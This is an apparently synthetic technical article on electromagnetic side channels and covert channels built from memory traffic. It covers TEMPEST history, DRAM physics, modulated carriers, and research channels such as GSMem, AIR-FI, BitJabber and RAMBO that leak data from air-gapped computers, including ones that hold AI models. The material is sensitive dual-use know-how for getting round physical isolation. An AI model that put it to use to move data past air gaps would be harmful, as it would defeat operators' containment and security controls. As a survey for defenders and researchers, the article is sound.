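# Software-induced physical side channels: how memory access disturbs nearby hardware and leaks through electromagnetic emissions

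## What a side channel is, and what an air gap is meant to stop

A side channel is a physical or timing by-product of computation that unintentionally leaks information. Memory is a common source of these by-products. Each time a program reads or writes data, electric charge moves through the memory chips and the wires connecting them to the processor, giving off weak radio waves that a nearby receiver can pick up. The same accesses can also drain charge from neighbouring memory cells and flip the bits they hold. Both effects matter for isolated computers, such as those that control power stations or hold AI models, because isolation usually means cutting the network connections and neither effect needs a network.

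An IBM 1401 mainframe in Reykjavik provided an early, harmless demonstration. The computer reached Iceland in 1964, and Jóhann Gunnarsson, the engineer who maintained it, used it to play music. He put an AM radio next to the computer, whose poorly shielded memory made the radio hum, and changed the pitch by running programs that exercised the memory. His son, the composer Jóhann Jóhannsson, told Lillington in *Computer connection inspires composer* that these programs were "nonsense commands" whose only purpose was to produce tones.

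Accounts differ on who found the trick. Physics Today's *IBM 1401 Mainframe, the Musical* (2007), relaying a report from Wired, says Gunnarsson noticed the hum himself, but his son recalled that Gunnarsson had learned the method on an engineering course in Germany. The letters collected in the Computer History Museum's *Johann Johannsson & father Johann Gunnarsson* fit the son's version better. In them, a member of the team that restored the museum's own 1401s mentions the "standard" radio music program for the machine and describes playing an Icelandic song with it. So the effect was repeatable, and IBM's engineers probably knew about it.

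The 1401 kept its bits in magnetic cores, small rings that take a sizeable pulse of current to switch, so its hum is a poor guide to what a modern computer emits. Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2014), in *A Practical Methodology for Measuring the Side-Channel Signal Available to the Attacker*, measured three laptops. They compared 11 processor instructions in pairs, repeating each pair many times so that the tiny difference between the two added up to a measurable signal. Addition and subtraction looked almost alike, whereas an access to main memory stood out clearly from work inside the processor. Inside Science's report on the tests described writing to memory as by far the "loudest" operation, and quoted Prvulovic on antennas that cost from $400 down to $1. But in the paper, data from the processor's large on-chip cache (a store of recently used data) gave a signal that was just as easy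 to recognise at short range as an access to main memory. Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015), in *FASE*, traced some of the strongest and farthest-reaching signals to oscillations that are present anyway, such as a clock, and that grow stronger or weaker with processor or memory activity.

### Side channels, covert channels and fault injection

In a side-channel attack, an outsider measures a by-product of software doing its ordinary work under its owner's control, and learns a secret that nobody meant to release. Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues (2016), in *Physical Key Extraction Attacks on PCs*, sent carefully chosen encrypted messages to a laptop and recorded the faint whine of its electronics as it decrypted them. Without installing anything on the laptop, they could work out a 4,096-bit secret key within an hour. They demonstrated the attack from as far as 10 metres away with a parabolic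 microphone.

In a covert channel, the attacker controls a program on the isolated machine, and that program deliberately varies some by-product of its own activity so that a cooperating receiver can read a message from it. The program already has the data but has no permitted way to send it out, and the covert channel carries it across the boundary. Because the program chooses what the hardware does, it can make the signal stronger and more regular than ordinary software would. Unlike an eavesdropper, the attacker must first get hostile software onto the machine. Gunnarsson's radio illustrates both cases. The steady hum was an emission that anyone nearby could have studied, and the tune was a message that a program sent on purpose, although sending it broke no rule.

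Fault injection works in the opposite direction. The attacker causes a hardware error, such as a flipped bit, to change what a system does. He may use equipment placed beside the machine, but the most important attacks on memory use an ordinary program running on it. In Rowhammer, for example, the program repeatedly accesses one part of a memory chip to corrupt data next to it. No one has to receive a signal, because the error changes the victim's own data. This may give the attacker extra privileges or simply make the system produce a wrong answer.

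Information can leak through timing as well as through physical emissions. In a timing channel, one program measures how long its own operations take and infers from the delays what another program is doing with shared hardware. For example, in *DRAMA*, Pessl, Gruss and colleagues (2016) sent up to 2 megabits a second between programs that ran on separate processors and shared no memory contents, using the delays that each program caused in the memory chips they both used. The receiver in a timing channel has to run code on the same machine, or at least exchange messages with it over a network. The receiver in a physical channel uses an antenna, a microphone or a voltage probe, and may never have touched the computer. Removing the network therefore stops a remote observer from measuring delays, but it does not stop an observer from picking up radio waves.

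### From cipher machines to computer screens

Military engineers encountered this problem before commercial computers existed. *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem* (1972), an internal history by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes an early case. According to a press report reposted by Information Security News, the history appeared in the agency's secret in-house journal. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletypewriter messages with a Bell Telephone device, the 131-B2, which mixed each message with a one-time tape. This kind of cipher is mathematically unbreakable if the tape's characters are random and the tape is used properly. In 1943, a researcher at a Bell laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope on the far side of the lab showed a spike each time the machine stepped. He could read the unencrypted message from the spikes.

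The Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, doubted that anyone could exploit such faint signals in the field, so Bell's engineers ran a test in New York. They recorded signals for roughly an hour from a building about 80 feet from the Corps' cipher centre on Varick Street. Three or four hours later, they produced about 75% of the text that the centre had been processing.

Bell then proposed the remedies that defenders still use: shielding against radiated signals, filtering on power and signal lines, and masking, or burying a signal among others. The company built a shielded and filtered mixer, but the Corps rejected it because the enclosure trapped heat and made the machine hard to maintain and operate. Commanders instead got a warning and advice to control a zone about 100 feet across. The matter lapsed until 1951, when the Central Intelligence Agency rediscovered the leak in the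 same model of mixer and reported reading plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. A new rule required intelligence stations to control 200 feet in every direction, to run at least ten teletypewriters at once, or to obtain a waiver. According to the NSA history, the 200-foot figure was "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain, and no measurement had shown that interception failed beyond it. The agency also tested its other cipher machines, and every one of them radiated. It gave the problem the cover name TEMPEST, which people now also use for the countermeasures.

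How often anyone used such signals for spying is much less clear. According to the NSA history, an officer in Japan found a concealed antenna in 1962 at a hospital about a hundred feet from an American cipher centre, and by the next day it had vanished. This suggests eavesdropping but does not establish that anyone recovered a message. Decades later, Kuhn (2006), in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, could still find few published cases in which an attacker had benefited from compromising emissions. Secrecy would hide successes as well as failures, so little can be inferred about the true number from the published cases.

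In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure it would not pass the data to the program's owner. Even if the program is forbidden to write files or send messages, it can, for instance, alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program running at the same time can read a message from the changes in the system's speed. Lampson called such routes covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all". His examples were all within one computer system, but later researchers extended the term to channels that use sound, heat and radio.

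Two of his arguments carry over as well. A designer has to list the channels before blocking them, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every one in a system of even moderate complexity. He also pointed out that a small effect does not make a channel safe. With suitable coding the message gets through reliably however slight the effect, so long as it is not zero, though perhaps very slowly. Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel puts numbers to this:

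C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the greatest possible rate in bits per second, B the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N the ratio of signal power to noise power. For a band of 1,000 hertz and a signal with a thousandth of the power of the noise, the limit is about 1.4 bits a second, and a 4,096-bit key would take about 47 minutes to leak. A real receiver would be slower, but weakening a signal mostly delays the leak rather than preventing it. Lampson proposed letting the customer dictate everything that the program feeds into a covert channel, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. Where that is too burdensome, he suggested only setting an upper bound on the channel's capacity.

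*Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (van Eck, 1985) made radio leakage from computers widely known to the public. Van Eck, who worked at the laboratories of the Dutch post and telephone company, showed that an ordinary television could display the contents of a computer screen elsewhere. Screens of the time drew their picture line by line, as televisions did, and amplified the video signal to several hundred volts, so the leaked signal closely resembled a television broadcast. An addition costing about $15 steadied the picture. The Dutch radio authorities had already received complaints from people whose televisions showed data from a nearby travel agency.

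He measured some of his distances and estimated others. With a simple antenna he obtained a clear picture at about 50 metres from displays in plastic cases and at about 10 metres from those in metal. He then estimated maximum ranges of about 1 kilometre and 200 metres. By his figures, a directional antenna adds at least 10 decibels and reflecting objects add up to 3, which explains only part of this twentyfold increase. Where field strength is inversely proportional to distance, 13 decibels multiply the range by about 4.5, from 50 metres to about 220. The rest depends on his finding that the displays radiated most strongly at frequencies between the television bands, where his receiver could not tune. The measured 50 metres is therefore the firmer result. It came from equipment that stayed within the interference limits then under discussion, which were meant to protect radio and television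 reception, not to keep data secret.

### What an air gap and a shielded room assume

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and less trusted systems. Operators remove or disable wireless hardware, leave network cables unconnected to anything outside, and carry data in and out on physical media such as USB drives. This assumes that information can leave a computer only through interfaces built for that purpose. Genkin and colleagues call a program's control over its own outputs "a convenient fiction", because the hardware also produces currents, fields, sound and heat that may depend on the data. An operator who relies on an air gap alone has to assume that nobody is close enough to measure these effects, or that they reveal nothing of value.

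Many operators also assume that hostile software will not get in, but the Stuxnet malware reached an Iranian nuclear plant on removable media. Malware that crosses an air gap still has no network connection for sending data back to the attacker, which makes a covert channel worth the effort.

A shielded room surrounds the equipment with metal, on the assumption that the metal weakens the fields enough and that no gap or cable carries them past it. Unlike an air gap, it does not depend on the software being trustworthy or on nobody listening nearby, provided that the walls weaken even the strongest signal a malicious program could produce. Van Eck described how hard it is to shield a single display. A closed metal case would almost eliminate the radiation, but the user must see the screen and reach the keyboard, cables have to enter, and most units need openings for air. A room full of computers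 likewise needs doors, power and cooling. Van Eck reported shorter ranges for displays in metal cases, so a partial shield still left the picture readable from closer by.

Against fault injection neither measure helps once a hostile program is running, because the bits flip inside the boundary.

### How main memory works

Main memory in almost every computer is DRAM, short for dynamic random-access memory. It stores each bit in a cell made of a tiny capacitor, whose electric charge represents a 0 or a 1, and a transistor that acts as a switch. The charge leaks away by itself, so the memory has to restore every cell at regular intervals, which is called refresh. Each row of cells receives one refresh per refresh window, which is normally 64 milliseconds for the DDR3 and DDR4 generations of memory.

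The cells sit in rectangular grids called banks. According to Pessl and colleagues, each group of chips that work together in a typical PC has 8 banks in DDR3 and 16 in DDR4. They list between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁷ rows per bank, and often 2¹⁰ columns. Each column position holds 64 bits, so a row with 2¹⁰ columns holds 8 kilobytes, and a bank with 2¹⁶ such rows holds 512 megabytes.

To fetch even one byte from this grid, the memory must first open the entire row that contains it, a step called row activation. The switches along the row close, and the capacitors share their charge with sensing circuits, which amplify the small differences and hold the row's contents in a row buffer. Sensing disturbs the stored charge, so the same circuits also restore it. Further requests to the open row are quick because the buffer supplies them. A request for another row in the same bank takes longer because the memory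 must close the open row before activating the new one. The *DRAMA* channel exploits this delay. Many requests never reach DRAM because the processor finds the data in its caches, so how often a program activates rows depends on how much of its data the caches can hold, as well as on how much it reads and writes.

The bus, a set of parallel wires on the circuit board, connects the processor to the memory modules. On a PC, 64 of these wires carry data, and others carry commands and addresses. A clock signal, a square wave of roughly 0.8 to 1.6 gigahertz in DDR4, synchronizes the two ends, and data moves on both its rising and its falling edge. At 3,200 million transfers a second, the 64 data wires carry 25.6 gigabytes a second. Graphics and AI processors use other kinds of DRAM with wider or faster buses, but these also store data in rows of cells that need refreshing. In normal operation,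 the clock keeps running whether or not a program needs memory, while activations and data transfers rise and fall with the program's work.

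## Why memory traffic gives off radio signals

When a wire on the memory bus switches between 0 and 1, a short pulse of current moves charge onto or off the wire. Current flows only in closed loops, so each pulse returns to its source through the ground and power layers of the circuit board. The outward and return paths form a long, thin loop. Opening a row of memory also produces pulses. Opening an 8-kilobyte row makes 65,536 sensing circuits, one for each bit, switch at almost the same moment, and the memory chips draw the current for this from the board's power supply.

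A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, which in turn produces an electric field, and part of the energy travels away as a radio wave. For a loop much smaller than the wavelength, the radiated electric field in the strongest direction is

E = 120π² I A / (λ² r)

Here E is the field in volts per metre, I the current in amperes, A the loop's area in square metres, λ the wavelength in metres and r the distance in metres. Doubling the frequency halves the wavelength, which quadruples the field. A current of 1 milliamp at 1,200 megahertz in a 1-square-centimetre loop produces a field of about 0.6 millivolts per metre at 3 metres, which an ordinary radio receiver can pick up. At 1 megahertz, the same current in the same loop radiates a field 1.44 million times weaker.

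Cables can radiate far more than the board. Normally the outgoing and returning currents in a cable lie side by side, and their fields almost cancel. But small voltage differences across the board can push current in the same direction along all of a cable's conductors. This current returns through the surroundings, so nothing in the cable cancels its field. At 30 megahertz, a single microamp of this current in a 1-metre cable radiates as strongly as 16 milliamps in the 1-square-centimetre loop. Computers can also leak with no peripherals attached, as *Experimental Demonstration of Electromagnetic Information Leakage From Modern Processor-Memory Systems* (Zajic and Prvulovic, 2014) found with three laptops and a desktop.

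The field induces a tiny voltage in the receiving antenna. A spectrum analyser, the instrument used in most of these experiments, then shows how much power arrives at each frequency. Engineers compare these powers in decibels, where a difference of 10 decibels is a factor of ten and 20 decibels is a factor of a hundred.

### How activity changes a carrier

A program may switch between busy and quiet phases of memory traffic some thousands of times a second. This is much slower than the memory clock, and currents that vary this slowly barely radiate. The variation can still reach a distant antenna if it changes the strength of a faster oscillation, called a carrier, that radiates well. Changing a carrier's strength in this way is called amplitude modulation, and AM radio stations use it to send speech.

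Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, recorded emissions from graphics processors running neural networks and described them with a simplified model. For any kind of program, it reads

s_EM(t) = s_carrier(t) · s_activity(t)

The term s_EM(t) is the signal the hardware emits at time t. The carrier term, s_carrier(t), is the oscillation the hardware would emit if its workload never changed. The activity term, s_activity(t), is a factor that varies with the workload. Xiao and colleagues built this term from steps, one for each memory access. For a memory clock, the activity term does not fall to zero when the memory is idle, because the clock keeps running.

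To see what the multiplication does, take a carrier of strength A and frequency f_c, and let the traffic rise and fall smoothly f_a times a second. The activity term is then 1 + m cos(2πf_a t), where m is the fraction by which the traffic changes the carrier's strength. The product is

A cos(2πf_c t) + (mA/2) cos(2π(f_c + f_a)t) + (mA/2) cos(2π(f_c − f_a)t)

The first part is the unchanged carrier. The other two are sidebands, weaker signals just above and just below the carrier, which contain all the information about the traffic. In *FASE*, Callan and colleagues recorded a carrier at 1,023.5 kilohertz with sidebands about 43 kilohertz to either side, matching the rate at which their test program switched between memory accesses and work inside the processor.

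Real signals are more complicated than the model. Digital circuits produce sharp pulses instead of smooth waves, so their signals contain harmonics, which are additional carriers at whole-number multiples of the basic frequency. Several kinds of activity can modulate the same carrier, and activity can shift a carrier's frequency as well as its strength. The antenna also picks up radio stations, unrelated signals from the same computer and noise.

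### Which carriers programs modulate

A computer emits thousands of steady signals, but only a few change with what its software does. To find those few, Callan and colleagues made a program alternate between two activities at five slightly different rates. When the rate changed, the program's sidebands shifted in frequency by the same amount, while radio stations and unrelated computer signals stayed at the same frequencies. The method worked without shielding in a large city with hundreds of radio stations nearby. The researchers tested a desktop with an Intel Core i7 processor and three laptops with processors from 2002, 2007 and 2010, placing the antenna 30 centimetres from each machine. On all four, they found the same three kinds of carrier, produced by voltage regulators, memory refresh and the DRAM clock.

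A voltage regulator converts a supply of, for example, 12 volts to the 1 or 2 volts that chips need by switching it on and off, typically 200,000 to 500,000 times a second, and smoothing the result. When the memory draws more current, the output voltage sags, and the regulator compensates by leaving the switch on for more of each cycle. This changes the strength of the emission at the switching frequency and all its harmonics. On the desktop, the memory's regulator switched at 315 kilohertz, and separate regulators supplied the processor cores and the part of the processor that communicates with memory. Alternating accesses between main memory and a small cache modulated the emissions from the regulators for the memory and its interface but had no significant effect on those from the cores' regulator, while alternating between two caches modulated only the cores' regulator. An observer who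 can separate these signals can therefore estimate each component's power use roughly, without attaching a probe.

Prvulovic, Zajić and colleagues (2017), in *A Method for Finding Frequency-modulated and Amplitude-modulated Electromagnetic Emanations in Computer Systems*, automated the search and measured the strength of the signals. On a Core i7 desktop, again from 30 centimetres, the sidebands of a 315-kilohertz regulator were 28 decibels above the background, a factor of about 630 in power, and sidebands were still detectable around the regulator's twelfth harmonic. On a laptop, the strongest carrier was a 383-kilohertz regulator whose frequency changed with activity, so the simple product model does not describe it. A phone's signal at 1.6 megahertz was 30 decibels above the background, but they measured it with a small probe laid directly on the phone, so this figure cannot be compared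 with the desktop's.

In DDR3 memory, the processor's memory controller has to send a refresh command every 7.8 microseconds on average, which is about 8,200 commands in each 64-millisecond refresh window, or 128,000 a second. Each command takes only about 200 nanoseconds, and such short, regular pulses produce many harmonics of similar strength. Callan and colleagues first noticed the harmonics at 512 and 1,024 kilohertz, and found the fundamental frequency of 128 kilohertz only by holding a probe close to the memory. Three of their four machines had this fundamental frequency, and the fourth, an AMD laptop, had one of 132 kilohertz.

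Unlike the other carriers, the refresh signal was strongest when the memory was idle and weakest under continuous traffic. The researchers' explanation was that a busy controller postpones refresh commands and catches up later, which makes their timing irregular and spreads the energy over many frequencies. They could not conclusively prove that refresh caused the signal, but its frequency, location and response to traffic all fit. They suggested that randomising the timing of the commands, which the memory standards permit, would probably fix the problem.

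The DRAM clock times the switching of the bus wires, so when memory is busier, more current flows at the clock frequency and the emission is stronger. On the desktop this carrier was near 333 megahertz. The processor's own clock gave only weak emissions, and Callan and colleagues saw no change in them with processor activity. That result may not hold for other hardware. Zajic, Prvulovic and Chu (2017), in *Path Loss Prediction for Electromagnetic Side-Channel Signals*, found activity sidebands around harmonics of the processor clock on a simple experimental board.

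### Why spreading the clock does not hide the activity

Regulations limit how strongly a computer may emit at any one frequency above 30 megahertz, and a steady clock concentrates its energy at a single frequency and its harmonics. Manufacturers therefore use spread-spectrum clocking, which moves the clock frequency back and forth to spread the same total power over a small range. Callan and colleagues give the example of a 333-megahertz clock that sweeps down to 332 megahertz and back every 100 microseconds. A receiver tuned to a band 100 kilohertz wide then picks up the clock only about a tenth of the time, so the average power in that band falls by about 10 decibels.

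The information survives because the sweep changes the carrier's frequency but not its strength. In the model, the carrier becomes A cos(2πf_c t + φ(t)), where φ(t) is a phase shift that builds up as the clock frequency moves. The activity term still multiplies A as before. A receiver can take in the whole range of the sweep, which lets in more noise, or it can follow the sweep, which is regular, and recover the full signal. *BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos), a study of deliberate signalling through memory traffic, also found that spreading lowers the signal-to-noise ratio but that a receiver can largely undo the effect. Callan and colleagues conclude that predictable spreading makes the leak harder to find but does not prevent it. The sidebands are smeared in the same way as the carrier and often overlap it.

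### Near field and far field

Unlike radio waves, the fields close to a source store energy around it and return most of that energy to the source in every cycle. They also weaken more steeply with distance. For a source much smaller than the wavelength, the radiated wave becomes stronger than these fields at a distance of roughly the wavelength divided by 2π.

DDR4-2400 memory makes 2,400 million transfers a second, two per clock cycle, so its clock runs at 1,200 megahertz. Radio waves at that frequency have a wavelength of 25 centimetres, which puts the boundary between the near and far fields at about 4 centimetres. An antenna outside the computer's case is therefore likely to be in the clock's far field. For a current that varies 100 times a second, the wavelength is 3,000 kilometres, so every practical distance is in the near field.

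| Source | Frequency | Wavelength | Boundary (λ/2π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly varying supply current | 100 Hz | 3,000 km | about 480 km |
| Memory voltage regulator | 315 kHz | 950 m | about 150 m |
| Desktop DRAM clock in *FASE* | 333 MHz | 90 cm | about 14 cm |
| DDR4-2400 clock | 1,200 MHz | 25 cm | about 4 cm |

The boundary is less sharp for larger sources. A memory module is about 13 centimetres long, and if all of it radiates at 1,200 megahertz, the field reaches its simple far-field pattern only about 14 centimetres away.

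In the far field, field strength is inversely proportional to distance and received power to the square of distance, so received power drops by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. In the near field of a small current loop, the magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance and received power with the sixth power, a drop of 18 decibels per doubling. The magnetic near field of a short, open stretch of current falls with the square of the distance, so received power drops by 12 decibels per doubling.

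Zajic and colleagues tested both regions on a board whose chip they had configured as a simple processor, with no operating system and nothing else running on it. At 215 kilohertz, their measurements did not match the pure loop behaviour they expected, so they added a short stretch of current to the loop in their model. In this model, received power is proportional to 1/r⁴ + 1/r⁶, where r is the distance in metres, and this fitted the data up to 3 metres. The formula gives a loss of about 55 decibels between 25 centimetres and 3 metres, compared with 22 for a far-field signal. On this board, comparisons involving main memory gave a weaker signal than comparisons between operations inside the processor, so memory is not the strongest source on every machine.

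The ordinary far-field law fitted well at about 1 and 2.6 gigahertz, around harmonics of the processor clock. The sidebands were 20 to 30 decibels weaker than the carrier, which in the model means that the activity changed the carrier's strength by roughly 6 to 20 per cent. They were also 20 to 30 decibels above the equipment's noise floor, and the researchers could still detect them at 3 metres. The published curves stop there, so they do not show where the signal would disappear.

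Because of these decay laws, the strongest signal on a laboratory bench may not travel farthest. A regulator's signal may be the strongest at 30 centimetres, but an antenna in the next room is still in the regulator's near field, where the signal fades quickly. A memory clock's signal may be weaker up close, but it loses much less strength over the same distance.

### How much signal one instruction produces

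In their 2014 laptop measurements, Callan and colleagues alternated between runs of the two instructions in each pair 80,000 times a second, so that any difference between them appeared as a signal at 80 kilohertz. They measured the power in a narrow band around that frequency and divided it by the number of instruction pairs executed each second. This gave the energy an observer receives from one instance of the difference, in zeptojoules (10⁻²¹ joules).

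With the antenna 10 centimetres from a laptop with an Intel Core 2 Duo processor, the signal energy from reading main memory differed from that of an addition by 4.2 zeptojoules. Comparing addition with itself should have given zero but gave 0.7, which indicates how much of a reading comes from noise and imperfections in the test. On a laptop with a much older Pentium 3 M, a memory read differed from an addition by about 26 zeptojoules. The researchers suggest that the newer laptop's lower leakage may be an unintended result of lower voltages and fewer changes on the wires between processor and memory. On an AMD laptop, a memory read differed from an addition by 12 to 14 zeptojoules, and a division differed by about as much.

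The results were easy to reproduce. Ten repeats over several days differed by about 5% on average. *A new approach for measuring electromagnetic side-channel energy available to the attacker* (Callan, Popovic and colleagues, 2015) reported similarly small variation on three laptops and a desktop.

The evidence is weaker at longer distances. At 50 and 100 centimetres from the Core 2 Duo laptop, a memory read differed from an addition by about 1.2 zeptojoules, while comparisons among operations inside the processor had mostly dropped to 0.6 or 0.7. Callan and colleagues concluded that memory accesses were by far the easiest operations to distinguish at those distances. But comparing a memory read with another memory read, which should give no signal, produced 1.7 zeptojoules, more than the comparison with addition. Moving the antenna from 50 to 100 centimetres also left the measurements almost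 unchanged, although a near-field signal should have fallen by at least 12 decibels.

Both oddities make sense if most of what the antenna received at those distances was background noise. Memory reads are slow, so the program completes fewer pairs each second, and dividing the same noise by fewer pairs gives a larger value. The 10-centimetre figures do not have this problem, because the measured difference between a memory read and an addition was much larger than the difference between two memory reads. The modulated carriers are better evidence that memory activity can be picked up from farther away.

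### What limits an observer

Heat produces noise in any receiver, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ watts per hertz of bandwidth at room temperature, and real equipment adds more. In the laptop measurements, the noise floor was around 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts per hertz, or 6,000 zeptojoules. A difference of a few zeptojoules therefore has to occur between one and two thousand times before its total energy equals the noise, and more times than that before an observer can be confident of it.

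A receiver with a wider bandwidth picks up more of this noise. The laptop measurements used a resolution of 1 hertz, which keeps noise very low but takes about a second of observation. To follow activity that changes a thousand times a second, a receiver needs a bandwidth of roughly a kilohertz or more, which lets in a thousand times as much noise. An observer therefore needs a stronger signal to see fast changes than to see slow ones.

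An observer can ease this trade-off by averaging recordings of a repeated operation. If the recordings can be lined up, averaging a thousand of them improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 30 decibels without losing detail. Encryption software often provides such repetition because it reuses the same key. A 30-decibel gain extends the range about 32 times in the far field, but only about three times in the near field of a small loop.

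Interference from other equipment is often a bigger obstacle than noise in the receiver. Regulators and refresh circuits emit in the same part of the spectrum as long-wave and AM radio. Other computers add their own carriers, and their refresh signals lie close together because a standard governs refresh timing. An observer therefore knows where to look but has more difficulty separating one machine from its neighbours. The Georgia Tech researchers did not test this separation, since they measured one machine at a time. In the laptop measurements, they also turned off wireless devices and closed other applications. Their programs kept the processor almost fully loaded with a regular, repeating pattern, which ordinary software seldom does.

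## Signals that software sends on purpose through memory traffic

An attacker who controls a program on the isolated machine can overcome some of these limits by maintaining a regular pattern of memory traffic for hours and configuring the receiver to detect it. In the simplest scheme, the program accesses memory heavily for a fixed time to send a 1 and stays idle for the same time to send a 0, so the memory's emission is stronger during a 1. The program needs no radio hardware or administrator rights, because every program may read and write its own memory.

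System Bus Radio, a program William Entriken released in 2016, repeats Gunnarsson's trick on modern laptops. It plays a tune through a nearby AM radio by timing its memory accesses. It sends no data, only a melody, so it has no bit rate or error rate to compare with those of the experiments below.

### Phones and Wi-Fi adapters as receivers

In *GSMem*, Guri, Kachlon and colleagues (2015) used emissions from a computer's memory to send data to a mobile phone. Much of the memory then in use had a clock near 800 megahertz, close to the frequencies of some mobile networks, so a phone's antenna could pick up the emissions. A phone does not normally pass such raw signals to its software, so the researchers had to alter the firmware that runs its radio. The phone received data from 1 to 5.5 metres away, and a dedicated receiver did so from over 30 metres.

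A press article, *Cellphones can steal data from 'air-gapped computers'* (2015), stretched this to "virtually any cellphone" infected with malicious code, but the demonstration was more modest. According to eWeek's *Researchers Use Malware to Transmit Data Between Air-Gapped Computers*, the researchers' video showed a basic phone receiving a four-digit PIN, and Guri said older phones like it could receive only 1 to 2 bits a second. At that rate, a four-digit PIN, which holds about 13 bits, would take 7 to 13 seconds, and a 4,096-bit key would take 34 to 68 minutes.

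Guri (2020), in *AIR-FI*, moved the signal to the 2.4-gigahertz band that Wi-Fi uses. DDR4-2400 memory emits in this band without adjustment, because its emissions are near 2.4 gigahertz, twice its clock frequency. Two of his four desktop computers had such memory. The other two had slower memory, which he overclocked (ran above its rated speed) to bring its emissions into the band.

Guri first used a software-defined radio, a general-purpose receiver that digitises the signal and decodes it in software. It received 100 bits a second from both DDR4 machines. On the first, 8.75% of the bits were wrong at 1.8 metres and 22.5% at 2.1 metres. On the second, 3.75% were wrong at 2.1 metres. He also used an ordinary USB Wi-Fi adapter, which received 1 or 10 bits a second over similar distances, depending on how it collected its readings. The adapter's chip can report raw signal strengths to software,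 but with many other devices the attacker would have to compromise the Wi-Fi firmware first. Guri proposes phones, laptops and smart watches as receivers, but he didn't test them.

Distance did not reliably predict signal strength in these tests. On the first machine, the signal was 5 decibels above the noise at 90 centimetres, 20 decibels at 1.8 metres and 3 decibels at 2.1 metres. Guri attributed such variation to local conditions and interference. Reflections are a likely cause, because the wavelength at 2.4 gigahertz is 12.5 centimetres, so moving an antenna by a few centimetres can change whether a reflected wave strengthens or cancels the direct one.

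Some of the error rates also seem to come from very little data. For the two DDR4 machines, the nonzero rates with the Wi-Fi adapter were 4.16%, 8.33% and 16.67%, all multiples of 1/24. Those with the software radio were 1.25%, 3.75%, 8.75% and 22.5%, all multiples of 1/80. This suggests that the test messages were about 24 and 80 bits long. If 80 bits arrive without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. For 24 bits, it could be as high as 12%.

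Guri reached the longest range, 8 metres, only by overclocking the machine's DDR3-1600 memory to one and a half times its rated speed. To do the same, an attacker would need more control over the machine than an ordinary program has. The software radio received 100 bits a second at this distance with almost no errors. For the Wi-Fi adapter at 1 bit a second, Guri gives error rates between 0 and 0.17%, including one of 0.02%. A rate of 0.02% means about one error in 5,000 bits, which would take 83 minutes to send at a single distance. He mentions no runs of that length, so the figures may be fractions printed as percentages. If so, the adapter's highest error rate was 17%.

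### Faster signals and longer distances

Zhan and colleagues reached far higher data rates in 2020 with BitJabber. Their program kept memory constantly busy and varied how fast it repeated its accesses, which moved the sidebands closer to or farther from the carrier. With eight distinguishable patterns, each signal carried three bits. The receiver, an inexpensive software radio, first undid the effect of spread-spectrum clocking. This step also scattered interference from other sources.

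With the antenna close to a Dell desktop with DDR3 memory, where the signal was strongest, BitJabber sent 300,000 bits a second with an error rate of 0.94%. The researchers then put the computer 50 centimetres from a 15-centimetre-thick wall and the receiver in the next room. At 100,000 bits a second, the error rate was just below 0.5% for this computer and about 0.3% for a second Dell.

The wall made little difference. Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos (2022), in *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel Based on EM Emanations*, found similar error rates at the same distance without a wall. The 2020 paper describes the wall as concrete, but the 2022 account calls it only an office wall, so the result is weak evidence about heavier construction.

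The 2022 paper added a newer desktop with DDR4-2400 memory and a partly plastic case. This machine sent 1,000 bits a second with about 0.1% errors at 6 metres, the longest distance the space allowed. The two Dells had metal cases, and the researchers found no antenna position beyond 4 metres that gave a usable signal. When they replaced one metal panel of a Dell's case with tempered glass, they saw strong emissions from more than 6 metres away. Differences between cases might also explain why one AIR-FI machine reached 8 metres and others about 2, but Guri lists only the machines' boards, processors and memory, not their cases.

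The 2022 paper's comparison of covert channels lists BitJabber at 300,000 bits a second and 6 metres, but no experiment combined that rate with that distance. The distance tests went no higher than 100,000 bits a second, and the 6-metre result with about 0.1% errors was at 1,000 bits a second. The comparison also lists GSMem at 1,000 bits a second and 5.5 metres, although the rate comes from a dedicated receiver and the distance from a phone.

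In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) returned to memory signals, using three desktops with Intel i7 processors and a better software radio than the one in his Wi-Fi tests. At 1,000 bits a second, he found no errors up to 2 metres, and 2 to 4% of the bits were wrong at 3 metres. At 100 bits a second, all three machines sent without errors up to 7 metres. At 5,000 bits a second and more, over 5% of the bits were usually wrong. RAMBO was slower than BitJabber had been four years earlier, and Guri's review of earlier radio channels does not mention BitJabber.

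The RAMBO measurements fit the physics described in the last section fairly well. The average signal fell by 30 decibels, from 38 decibels above the noise at 50 centimetres to 8 at 7 metres. The far-field law predicts a drop of 23 decibels over that distance, and the near-field law for a small loop predicts 69.

| Channel | Sending machine | Receiver | Distance and obstacles | Bits per second | Bit errors |
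|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSMem (2015) | Ordinary computer | Phone with altered firmware | 1–5.5 m | 1–2 on an older phone | – |
| GSMem (2015) | Ordinary computer | Dedicated receiver | Over 30 m at most | Up to 1,000, not necessarily at 30 m | 0.087% at 1,000 bits per second |
| AIR-FI (2020) | Two DDR4-2400 desktops | Software radio | 2.1 m | 100 | 3.75% and 22.5% |
| AIR-FI (2020) | Two DDR4-2400 desktops | USB Wi-Fi adapter | Up to 2.1 m | 10 | 0–8.33% |
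| AIR-FI (2020) | Overclocked DDR3 desktop | Software radio | 8 m | 100 | None at 8 m |
| BitJabber (2020) | DDR3 desktop, metal case | Software radio | Antenna close to the machine | 300,000 | 0.94% |
| BitJabber (2020) | Two DDR3 desktops, metal cases | Software radio | Next room, 15 cm wall | 100,000 | 0.3% and 0.5% |
| BitJabber (2022) | DDR4 desktop, metal and plastic case | Software radio | 6 m | 1,000 | About 0.1% |
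| RAMBO (2024) | Three desktops | Software radio | 3 m | 1,000 | 2–4% |
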